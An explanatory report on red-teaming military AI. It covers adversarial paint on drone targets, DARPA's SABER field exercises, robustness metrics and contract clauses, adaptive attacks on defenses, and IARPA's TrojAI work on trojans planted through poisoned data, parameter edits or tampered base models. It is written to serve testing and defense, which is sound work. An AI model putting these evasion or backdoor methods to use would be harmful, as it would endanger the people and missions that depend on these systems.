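A planner could start with MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, an ATLAS entry about crafting data that stops a model from identifying what it contains. The examples in the entry are malware detectors and biometric checks, so the planner has to work out what it means for a drone. The line in the test master plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry for the drone |
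|---|---|
| Attack | Evasion: the enemy paints a launcher so that the model misreads it |
| Attacker's knowledge | A: the full model, taken from a captured drone. B: only a substitute model, trained on the enemy's own photographs |
| Attacker's access | Can paint and position its own vehicles, but can't change the drone, its software or its training images |
| Mission effect | The crew doesn't report the launcher, so the artillery doesn't fire at it |
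| Measures | How often the model fails to label the vehicle "launcher," and how often the crew fails to report it |
| Resources | Access to the model's parameters, two machine-learning specialists for six weeks, four full-size launcher mock-ups, and a test range for a week |
| Test event | 100 flights during developmental testing, then a repeat of the stronger attack in operational testing with an ordinary crew |

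Each flight passes all four mock-ups. One has standard army paint, two have attack patterns A and B, and one has a random pattern in the same colors as A and B. The testers move the mock-ups around between flights so that no pattern always gets the best light.

Suppose the model misses the standard launcher on 8 of 100 flights, the random pattern on 12, pattern B on 25 and pattern A on 70. The random pattern result shows that unusual paint explains little of the failure. The gap between A and B shows how much the enemy could gain from capturing a drone. The margin of error on each figure is at most about 10 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation between similar flights, and a different pattern might do better or worse.

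Repeating the test with an ordinary crew shows whether the model's mistakes cause the crew to miss launchers. Soldiers who watch the video closely may recognize the launcher anyway. If they look only at the boxes marked "launcher," they could miss most of the launchers with pattern A.

The plan also needs to specify which version of the model the test will use. The specialists need six weeks to design the patterns, and the company retrains the model every few months. If a new version arrives just before the flights, pattern A may fail only because the specialists designed it for the old one. The program should either keep the same version until the flights are over or give the specialists time to update the pattern.

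## How are attacks on AI staged under battlefield conditions?

A field test like the one planned for the painted launchers has few published precedents. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense, began looking for teams to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones outdoors. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had already fooled many models, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled all the data and could see inside the model. The program's web page, *SABER*, says the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown."

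The department's manual on AI testing had required attacks on models since the previous December. But according to DARPA, nobody had a well-developed way to attack a complete military system under realistic conditions.

### Why laboratory results may not hold outdoors

A laboratory attack usually changes the model's input directly, while an enemy's attack has to reach the model through the scene and the sensor. The call for proposals for DARPA's program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), notes that in the field, light and weather vary, the camera and the target both move, and the sensor processes the picture before the model receives it. A digital pattern may also reproduce badly in paint or print.

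Distance alone can defeat a finely detailed pattern. An object's width in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

w = f·W / Z

Here W is the object's real width, Z is its distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a 10-centimeter stripe on a launcher covers 2 pixels from 100 meters away. From 400 meters it covers half a pixel and blurs into its neighbors. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, each stripe also looks half as wide.

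A pattern must also keep working from frame to frame. If it fools the hypothetical drone's model in 80 percent of frames, the "launcher" box still appears in the other 20 percent, and a flickering box may be enough to alert the soldier. A thermal camera might also detect engine heat under the paint.

DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single attack on a single image, but an enemy in the field can combine attacks, for instance by using jamming along with the paint.

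Errors can also spread through a self-driving vehicle. In the slide presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager describes how disturbed sensor data can corrupt the vehicle's model of its surroundings, and through that its route, speed and safety (Bastian, 2025). Even a good field test might miss an attack described in DARPA's call for proposals, in which an enemy poisons the training data so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges.

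### Physical patterns and simulated scenes

Some physical attacks need no elaborate pattern. Black-and-white stripes can make an autonomous vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The geometry of stereo vision suggests why. Two cameras side by side see the same point at slightly different positions, and the vehicle calculates the point's distance from that shift:

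Z = f·B / d

B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose the cameras are half a meter apart, f is again 2,000, and an obstacle stands 20 meters away. The correct shift is 50 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 20 centimeters, the stripes appear 20 pixels apart. Software that matches a stripe in one picture with the neighboring stripe in the other will calculate a shift of 70 or 30 pixels, and place the obstacle at about 14 or 33 meters. The vehicle might then brake too early or too late.

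This attack targets distance estimates, so it is weak evidence about whether paint can make a detector mislabel a launcher. A vehicle with a laser or radar sensor might also get the correct distance from that sensor.

Some "physical-world" tests are run on images rather than outdoors. *RedPhys* (2026) describes a platform for attacking models that answer questions about images of physical scenes, such as driving or grasping objects. It takes 832 test cases from existing benchmarks, each with a scene image, a question and a correct answer. Its developers applied 12 attack methods to each case and tried the results on 13 models, for 129,792 evaluations in all. Such an experiment can compare many attacks with few resources, but it can't show whether a printed pattern on a moving vehicle would still work in glare or dust, or from a different angle.

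Simulation could help testers decide what to try in the field. The 2026 white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends software that automatically searches simulated scenes for failures, because finding them in simulation costs far less than finding them after fielding. The search tools it describes still need work to cover jamming, false signals and the loss of sensors.

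### How SABER works

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools for attacking AI can assess a battlefield system more effectively than one without them. The program uses physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques together. According to Bastian's slides, no earlier work had combined all four into the sequences of steps that such tests need.

The red team might attack the invented drone by first breaking into the company's network and copying the model. It could then compute a pattern, paint it on a launcher, and interfere with the drone's thermal camera as the launcher comes into view. Each step makes the next one easier, and a failure at any point could spoil the attack.

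Bastian's slides mark eight places to attack the system. Three concern how the model is made. The red team can stage scenes that spoil the training data, break into the database that holds it, or tamper with the model itself. During use, the team can disturb the sensors, corrupt their link to the data store, degrade the feed to the model, or show the model a patch or a trojan's trigger. It can also probe the model to extract information. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model."

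SABER's red team must attack through the AI. It may use a cyberattack to change the model's parameters so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the program from repeating ordinary cyber tests. But a real enemy would take the easiest route, so SABER's results alone won't show whether the AI is the weakest part of a system.

DARPA planned two exercises with systems that other teams had already built:

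| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | A self-driving vehicle crossing rough terrain | Autonomous drones with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Video and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser ranging, radar | Video and thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
| Expected site | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
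| Program months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The later experiments add the contractors' new tools. The team can change its methods between experiments and so learn from failure, which a single field test would not allow.

The call for proposals did not promise the red team passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), however, describes levels of access ranging from full knowledge of the model to almost none. DARPA also planned to examine how hard the attacks are to notice and how they affect a human supervisor's decisions. It told bidders to consider effects on several sensors, so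 an attack that fools only the video camera may not be enough.

The exercises also include retraining the system. When one bidder asked whether the developers would definitely train on poisoned data, DARPA did not guarantee it. A real enemy could not be sure of it either, because the developers might discard the altered images.

### How DARPA scores the attacks

DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

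R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The θ terms are weights that add up to one. R rises when an attack reduces the system's performance more, or takes less time or money. DARPA wanted R to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment of each exercise, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

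Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 15 kilometers per hour, so P is 0.75. If T is 0.8, C is 0.6 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.40. If the red team then finds a way to mount the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises 48 percent to about 2.07, although the vehicle is no slower. A cheap attack is a greater worry because an enemy can repeat it widely, but a commander would still need to see P separately to know how the attack affects a mission.

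Bastian's slides call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks improve, so a low value would mean a high risk.

### What SABER has produced so far

At least three companies hold SABER contracts. BAE Systems received an award of $3,888,370, dated February 1, 2026, according to a copy of the official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million. DARPA planned to have one contractor combine everyone's tools into a single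 toolkit, but none of the announcements identifies that contractor.

The program started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a kickoff in early November 2025, but BAE's award came three months later. If the 24-month schedule began with that award, the first three experiments on the ground vehicle were due in June, August and November 2026. Web and news searches in late 2026 found no report of a completed experiment and no published results. Some experiments may have taken place without being reported, since participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

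The choice of ground vehicle is also uncertain. One bidder assumed in a question that it would come from RACER, a DARPA program for off-road driving, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer. In January 2026, after demonstrations with Army units, DARPA declared RACER ready to move to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). If SABER uses RACER, SABER's attacks will have come after that decision.

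DARPA plans to spend the last two months packaging the toolkit and the red team's procedures for others, including the operational test office, US Cyber Command and the Army's supplier of simulated threats. Bastian also wants software that recommends which attacks to try on a given system. The program does not cover developing defenses, but the red team will share feedback with the developers of the vehicle and the drones.

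A toolkit alone won't make such tests routine. Bastian's slides compare AI testing with cybersecurity testing, which runs from studying the requirements to the adversarial assessment. In 2025, AI testing went no further than isolated searches for vulnerabilities. The department also had no test site for combined attacks and no guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

### Matching a real enemy

An attack that works outdoors may still be beyond any enemy's abilities. SABER scores attacks higher if they are effective, fast and cheap, but the score doesn't account for whether a particular adversary has the skill or equipment to carry them out. That suits a research program looking for weaknesses, but an acquisition test also needs a threat-representative opposing force, meaning one with the skills and equipment of the expected enemy.

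DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes the Pentagon organization of that name, which DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency set up in 2000 to supply testers with intelligence and to check their stand-ins for enemy weapons, known as surrogates. A surrogate can be a physical object, such as a jammer, or a computer model. Developing one starts with an intelligence assessment of the enemy weapon, which sometimes draws on captured or purchased foreign equipment. Engineers then build the surrogate, and TETRA oversees a comparison with what is known about the real weapon and an assessment of the remaining uncertainty.

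In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures identified a way to imitate enemy lasers in upcoming tests of the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle (ATS-V). The lasers would degrade the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An enemy laser could drown out the faint returning light, or send a false echo that makes an object seem nearer. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) did not report that a test had taken place or specify how the laser would interfere with the sensor.

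To make such a test threat-representative, analysts would need to estimate the enemy laser's wavelength and power, its distance from the vehicle, and how well its crew could keep the beam on a moving vehicle. Testers would then measure the surrogate's beam against those estimates. An error in either step could change the result considerably. If the surrogate were twice as powerful as the real laser and stopped the vehicle from 1,000 meters away, the real laser would have the same effect only from about 700 meters, because a spreading beam in clear air weakens with the square of the distance.

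The laser attacks a sensor rather than a model, but it could make the model easier to attack. A vehicle that loses its lidar may have to judge distances with its cameras, and a striped obstacle might then mislead it. Testing the laser and the stripes separately could miss this combined effect.

In fiscal 2025 TETRA supported 14 validation efforts and completed more than 50 detailed models of threats that can respond to electronic warfare. Analysts can examine a captured jammer, but a threat-representative paint pattern is harder to produce because an enemy might compute a new one whenever it gets a newer copy of the drone's model. Testers would have to estimate what the enemy knows about the model and how skilled its specialists are, then let the red team design a pattern within those limits. TETRA was still developing the first version of an expert board for AI threats, like those it already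 runs for radar and infrared threats.

### Enemy equipment the ranges lack

Testers often lack suitable surrogates even for familiar weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 annual report, warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the department can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programs for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community for their operational tests.

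Testers are also short of physical equipment. DOT&E asked for more jammers for radar, satellite navigation and data links, and for surrogates for the lasers and microwave weapons that an enemy might use against aircraft. It said testers need aircraft that can imitate modern enemy fighters and a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. Cyber testers need more realistic target networks and better imitations of opposing forces. For unmanned systems, DOT&E recommended permanent test environments with surrogates that testers keep up to date, because drone threats can change quickly.

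DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with accurate shapes, reflective properties and coatings, and with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. This matters for the painted launcher because the drone's test plan calls for four full-size mock-ups. If they were plywood boxes of roughly the right size, the model might miss them because they didn't look like launchers, and the testers would learn much less about the paint.

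## How can robustness be measured and set as a condition of acceptance?

Even with accurate mock-ups, the army has to decide how many missed launchers would make it reject the drone. A contract can set that limit only if the army and the supplier agree on what to measure and which attacker to assume.

### Four measures

Suppose testers have 1,000 labeled pictures from the drone's camera. As before, f(x) is the model's label for picture x, y is the correct label, and S(x) is the set of scenes an enemy could create. An attack A turns x into an altered picture A(x) from that set. The results below are invented.

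| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of pictures with f(x) = y | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Robust accuracy under attack A | Share with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) = y | 570 of 1,000, or 57% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal | 380 of 950, or 40% |
| Certified accuracy | Share with f(x) = y and a proof that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) | 410 of 1,000, or 41% |

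In this example the attacker wants any wrong label, and the testers attack only the 950 pictures that the model gets right. The first three measures are then linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a model mislabels 380 of 950 altered pictures, an attack success rate of 40 percent. If the enemy specifically needs the label "truck," and only 190 of the pictures get it, the rate is 20 percent. A company could truthfully quote the lower figure, so the contract has to name the attacker's goal.

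The true robust accuracy on these pictures lies between 41 and 57 percent, because those that withstood the attack but couldn't be proven safe may or may not be vulnerable.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described one way to obtain a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and uses the label that the model gives most often. If that label wins on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

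R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, where each value is on a scale from 0 to 1. A painted patch 20 pixels square that shifts each of its 1,200 color values by 0.2 makes a change of size 6.9, approximately. This is more than 20 times R, so the guarantee does not cover the painted launcher.

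Other proofs use mathematical solvers, which scale poorly to large models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, while computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the drone's computer rounds its numbers.

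### Why a score needs a stated attacker

In the invented flight test of the painted launchers, the drone's model missed the launcher on 25 of 100 flights when the pattern's designers had only a substitute model, and on 70 when they had the real one. A robustness score therefore means little without a description of the attacker's knowledge, access, permitted changes and effort.

Researchers usually describe the attacks in a robustness test by their technical settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defense, names each attack and gives the number of search steps for most of them. It limits the change in each color value to 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which most people would hardly notice.

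A stronger attack can also change which model looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of image classifiers on the same 1,000 pictures under a 100-step search and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. Under the search, one model scored 48.4 percent and another 46.0 percent. Under AutoAttack, they scored 42.4 and 43.1 percent. A buyer who saw only the results of the 100-step search would have preferred the first model, which had no advantage under the stronger attack.

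The types of change that a test permits can matter even more. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap in robustness across types of change averaged 23.5 percentage points for 10 defended models.

### Attacks designed for a particular defense

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. Suppose the drone's company rounds every color value to one of eight levels before the model receives the picture. Most tiny changes disappear, so the model looks robust because ordinary attack software can't find a direction in which its error grows. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate directions as if it weren't there, then check each result with the rounding switched on. If the company adds random noise instead, the attacker can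 average the directions over many noisy copies of the picture.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used both techniques in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on hiding from the attacker which changes to an input would be useful. Their attacks broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, one group defeated the 13 defenses mentioned earlier, even though their inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

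People who design a defense have little reason to keep attacking it once it seems to work. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, makes weak testing less common but can miss weaknesses in new defenses. A buyer needs an independent team with time to study the defense the company delivers.

### The best recent scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models trained to resist attack, using pictures from three public collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

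| Pictures and permitted change | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each color value by up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total size up to 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each color value by up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, each color value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

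The last column compares each model with an undefended one of the same design, where Bunzel found an exact match. Papers on new defenses usually omit this comparison, so readers can't see what was given up for the protection. The drone's buyer could ask the company for both figures.

The most robust model in the first row labeled 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.28 percent under attack. It had only ten classes to choose from, and people would barely see the changes made to the pictures. Bunzel published these results in July 2026, but the models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes a defense that raised a small model's accuracy under a combination of attacks by about 5 percent, a modest gain.

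A contract that demanded 99 percent robust accuracy would go far beyond these results. Serious bidders might stay away, and others might look for a weak definition of "attack."

### How many attacks are enough?

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The bound is about 4.9 percent for 60 attacks and about 1 percent for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer.

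Sixty frames from one video show almost the same scene, so they do not count as 60 independent attacks. Repeated flights can mislead in the same way. If testers fly past each of six paint patterns ten times and no pattern ever works, they have made 60 flights but tested only six patterns. The upper bound on the share of such patterns that would work is then 39 percent.

The bound also applies only to attacks sampled the same way as those in the test. Suppose a computer program generates paint patterns, and one in 200 fools the drone. A test of 300 patterns would find none that works about 22 percent of the time. Testers would then report an upper bound of 1 percent, which would be correct because the true rate is 0.5 percent. But an enemy with a captured drone could try 1,000 patterns from the same program and have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

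An enemy might also use a method that the testers never tried, and the 300 failures provide no statistical evidence about such a method. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat.

A better plan is to have the red team find the strongest attack pattern it can, then fly the drone past it many times to measure how often the drone fails.

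### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. In traditional test designs, testers choose conditions in advance and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, which can make a machine-learning model look more predictable than it is. To find the worst cases, the department recommends red-teaming in sequence, so that each result helps testers choose the next attack.

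According to the guidebook, a model is commonly called robust either if small changes in its input have little effect or if its worst performance is still acceptable. A whole system is robust if it avoids unacceptable performance throughout its mission. The drone could meet that standard even with a fragile model if the crew reliably caught the model's mistakes.

In its guidance, the Department of Defense explains how to calculate ordinary measures such as accuracy, but provides no formula for attack success and no numerical threshold for robustness. It asks testers to create adversarial examples and develop their own measures of vulnerability. Its guidebook on autonomous systems, published seven months later, adds that programs should document their tolerance for risk and specify acceptable ranges of behavior before deployment, but it also leaves programs to set the numbers.

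*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a score based on checklists about how a company developed its system. The sample checklist covers subjects such as retraining, user feedback and cyber defenses. A good score might help testers decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how the model performs under attack.

According to an undated Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the developmental test office does not yet have a formally approved policy on testing AI. Manual 5000.101, as noted earlier, sets no level of resistance. A US or allied program may still have a numerical threshold in its contract or test plan, but these documents are often not public. The percentage targets in DARPA's SABER program are goals for improving the attacks, so they don't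 show how robust a system must be.

### Tools for running the tests

An earlier DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began work in 2020 and produced several public tools. Armory, a software test bed, runs attacks and defenses under the same settings so that other teams can repeat the results. IBM expanded its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.

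APRICOT lets researchers test a detector against physical adversarial patches without printing any. But MITRE designed the patches to fool particular older models, so a new detector that resists them has not been tested against an adaptive attack.

The Pentagon's current collection is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon refers testers to JATIC's website for test frameworks and information on automated tools. JATIC's software includes HEART, which extends IBM's toolbox to serve defense testers, and the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which imitates ordinary disturbances such as blur. The drone's testers could use HEART to search for a pattern that hides a launcher, then use the Natural Robustness Toolkit to check whether the pattern still works in a blurred picture.

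According to the department's guidebook, automated adversarial searches assume testers already have an accredited simulation, one that officials have approved for that use. Approval may be slow and expensive, because a model can react to details that people and older software ignore. For example, a simulation with unrealistic shadows might lead the search to a pattern that fools the model only in those shadows.

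### A sample clause for the drone

A contract clause for the painted-launcher attack might read as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The government's red team shall receive the delivered model, its parameters and a full description of its defenses. The team may paint or cover its own launchers with materials that a crew could apply in a day. It may not alter the drone or its training data.
2. Two specialists shall have six weeks to design patterns and shall choose the three strongest for full-size mock-ups.
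3. The drone shall fly past each pattern 100 times, at distances and angles and in light that the test plan fixes in advance. For each pattern, the model may fail to label the launcher on no more than 22 flights.
4. In the same conditions, the model shall correctly label at least 90 of 100 launchers in standard paint. It may label no more than 5 of 100 trucks as launchers.
5. Ordinary crews shall report at least 80 of 100 painted launchers within two minutes and make no more than five false reports.
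6. After any change to the model, onboard computer, camera or defenses, the red team shall design new patterns and repeat the test before the army fields the new version.

The limit is 22 misses in 100 independent flights because that result puts the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate for that pattern just under 30 percent. A drone with a true rate of 30 percent or more has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. But a drone with a true rate of 20 percent would fail about one time in four, so the company might reasonably ask for more flights.

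The clause assumes an enemy who has captured a drone and knows how its defenses work. This is a demanding standard, but reconnaissance drones fly over enemy territory and some will crash there. For a model that stays in a guarded headquarters, the army might assume an attacker who knows less.

### How a company could pass with a weak model

The company could make the model quicker to label something a launcher, so that it missed fewer painted launchers but raised more false alarms. In an example from the Department of Defense, if a contract for a chemical weapons detector rewards only detection, training may produce so many false alarms that troops can't use the device. Items 4 and 5 of the drone clause guard against this, but item 4 counts only trucks. A model that labeled every civilian car a launcher could still meet item 4, so the item should cover every kind of vehicle on the road.

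After a failed test, the company could add pictures of the three winning patterns to its training data. The model might then recognize those patterns but still miss the next one. Item 6 therefore requires new patterns after every change.

A complicated defense could use up the red team's six weeks without making the model robust. One check is to let the attack software change every pixel in a digital picture by any amount. It should then succeed almost every time, because it could replace the launcher with a truck. If it doesn't, the software isn't working properly, and its failure against realistic patterns is not evidence that the model is robust.

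The company might also press for easy flying conditions, such as distances at which a fine pattern blurs. Item 3 fixes the distances in advance, but the army still has to choose distances at which crews will use the drone.

This clause covers only the attacks it specifies. A drone could pass and still mistake inflatable decoys for launchers, or contain a trojan whose trigger never appeared in the test. An enemy with six months might find a pattern that two specialists missed in six weeks. The army would need separate clauses for decoys and tampered training data, and intelligence staff would have to judge whether six weeks is a realistic limit.

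### Standard thresholds or mission effect?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow argues that the Department of Defense lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. The memo recommends setting standard safety thresholds in procurement, running benchmark tests before the department awards a contract, red-teaming before deployment, and collecting results centrally. With common measures, the army could compare bidders and see whether a new version was worse than the last. A program manager under pressure to deliver would also find it harder to call a poor result good enough.

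A single pass mark for every system would be hard to justify. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each color value suits research on digital images, but an enemy using paint on a real object faces quite different limits. The harm from a model's failure also depends on the mission, as does the harm from a cyber flaw. The memo favors tests for specific uses over broad commercial measures.

The Department of Defense also warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can interfere with developing a model, which usually takes several rounds of training and testing. The army could specify its access to the model, the attacker and the measures in the original contract, and set the required scores after the first round of tests. It would have to set them before the acceptance test, because otherwise the company could argue for whatever score it had just achieved.

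Protection against attack can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Suppose the original drone model finds 92 of 100 launchers in standard paint but only 30 of 100 with the strongest pattern. A hardened version finds 84 and 65. If q is the share of launchers with the pattern, the two versions find equally many when

92(1 − q) + 30q = 84(1 − q) + 65q

If both versions raise the same number of false alarms, the army should prefer the hardened model when it expects the enemy to paint more than about 19 percent of its launchers. An enemy that learned how well the pattern worked would have good reason to paint them all.

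The sample clause would reject both versions. The hardened one misses 35 painted launchers instead of the permitted 22, and finds 84 standard ones instead of 90. Yet it finds more than twice as many painted launchers as the original, and an army at war might reasonably accept it. A threshold still helps in that case if the contract requires a named official to explain in writing why the army is accepting a drone that failed to meet it.

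## Can a buyer detect a trojan hidden in a delivered model?

The sample clause does not cover trojans, such as a hidden rule that any vehicle with a white diamond on its roof is a civilian car. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), describes how a trojan could similarly make a model that separates soldiers from civilians treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA funds research for US intelligence agencies, and its TrojAI program tested whether a buyer could find such a trojan in a finished model. The detectors often did well on models like those their developers had practiced on, but they can't certify that a model has no trojans.

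### How a trojan gets into a model

Attackers most often plant a trojan through the training data. An attacker copies some pictures of launchers, adds a white diamond to each roof and changes the label to "civilian car." Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on all the pictures, so the model learns to label launchers with the diamond as civilian cars while it learns to label the other pictures correctly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, cites a successful attack that altered 1 percent of the training data, and others that altered far less.

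A supplier or a dishonest employee can plant a trojan without altering the training data, by changing the model's parameters directly. In BadEdit, a method for language models, the attacker works out which stored association to overwrite and calculates the new parameters. The method needed only 15 clean examples and their altered counterparts, and in many tests the trigger then worked almost every time. Inspecting the original training data would not reveal the trojan, because the attack leaves that data unchanged.

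The company may also inherit a trojan from a public base model. Developers often start with such a model and train it further on their own pictures, and a trojan can survive this training. An attacker can download a popular base model, add a trojan and upload the result under a similar name. The drone's company could then deliver a trojaned model even though its staff were honest and its own pictures were clean.

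An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal a trojan, because its pictures lack the trigger, and testers can't try every possible trigger. Some TrojAI triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one color, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. Trying 20 shapes in 10 colors and 10 positions on each of the drone's four vehicle types would mean testing 8,000 combinations, and that would still leave out sizes, textures and filters. The effect can also be narrow. In one TrojAI example, a model missed the single zebra that carried a patch but detected all the others in the picture.

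### How TrojAI worked

IARPA announced the program in 2019 and started it in 2020, originally to detect trojans. In 2022 the agency extended it to more kinds of model and to removing trojans. IARPA assumed that an outside company had built the model and that the buyer had to check it with little or no access to the training data.

The chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International each led a team that developed detectors with university partners. NIST ran the tests with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

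The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. For the first rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a colored polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels. They also put polygons on signs where the trigger was not supposed to work, so the model had to learn the exact rule instead of reacting to any polygon. They tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to ordinary evasion attacks, because a detector could otherwise flag a badly trained model as trojaned.

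The challenge rounds began with image classification in June 2020 and moved on to text analysis, object detection, malware detection, agents that navigate simulated worlds, and large language models. In one simulation, the agent drove toward an obstacle instead of its target when other objects flanked or followed it. Because this trigger is a pattern of movement, an enemy could produce one like it by driving two trucks, without painting anything.

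In a typical round, the teams received some labeled models for practice, and NIST kept two more sets secret. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection, which kept people from inspecting the secret models by hand. For each model, a detector returned a probability that the model contained a trojan.

NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy. If p is the detector's probability that a model is trojaned, the penalty is −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.69, and teams had to halve that to beat an early round. But a single confident mistake, such as p = 0.01 for a trojaned model, adds a penalty of 4.6, so teams worked hard to adjust their probabilities. NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a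 randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in the model's parameters, which specialists also call weights. The tester does not have to run the model:

1. Collect many models of a similar design, some clean and some trojaned.
2. Summarize each layer of each model with numbers such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
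3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups by these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the delivered model and let the classifier score it.

A trojan can leave a trace in the weights of a model's last layer. Suppose it makes the model label every kind of vehicle a "civilian car" when a diamond appears in the image. The last layer must then map a much wider range of features to that label than to the others, so the weights leading to it often add up to an unusually large total.

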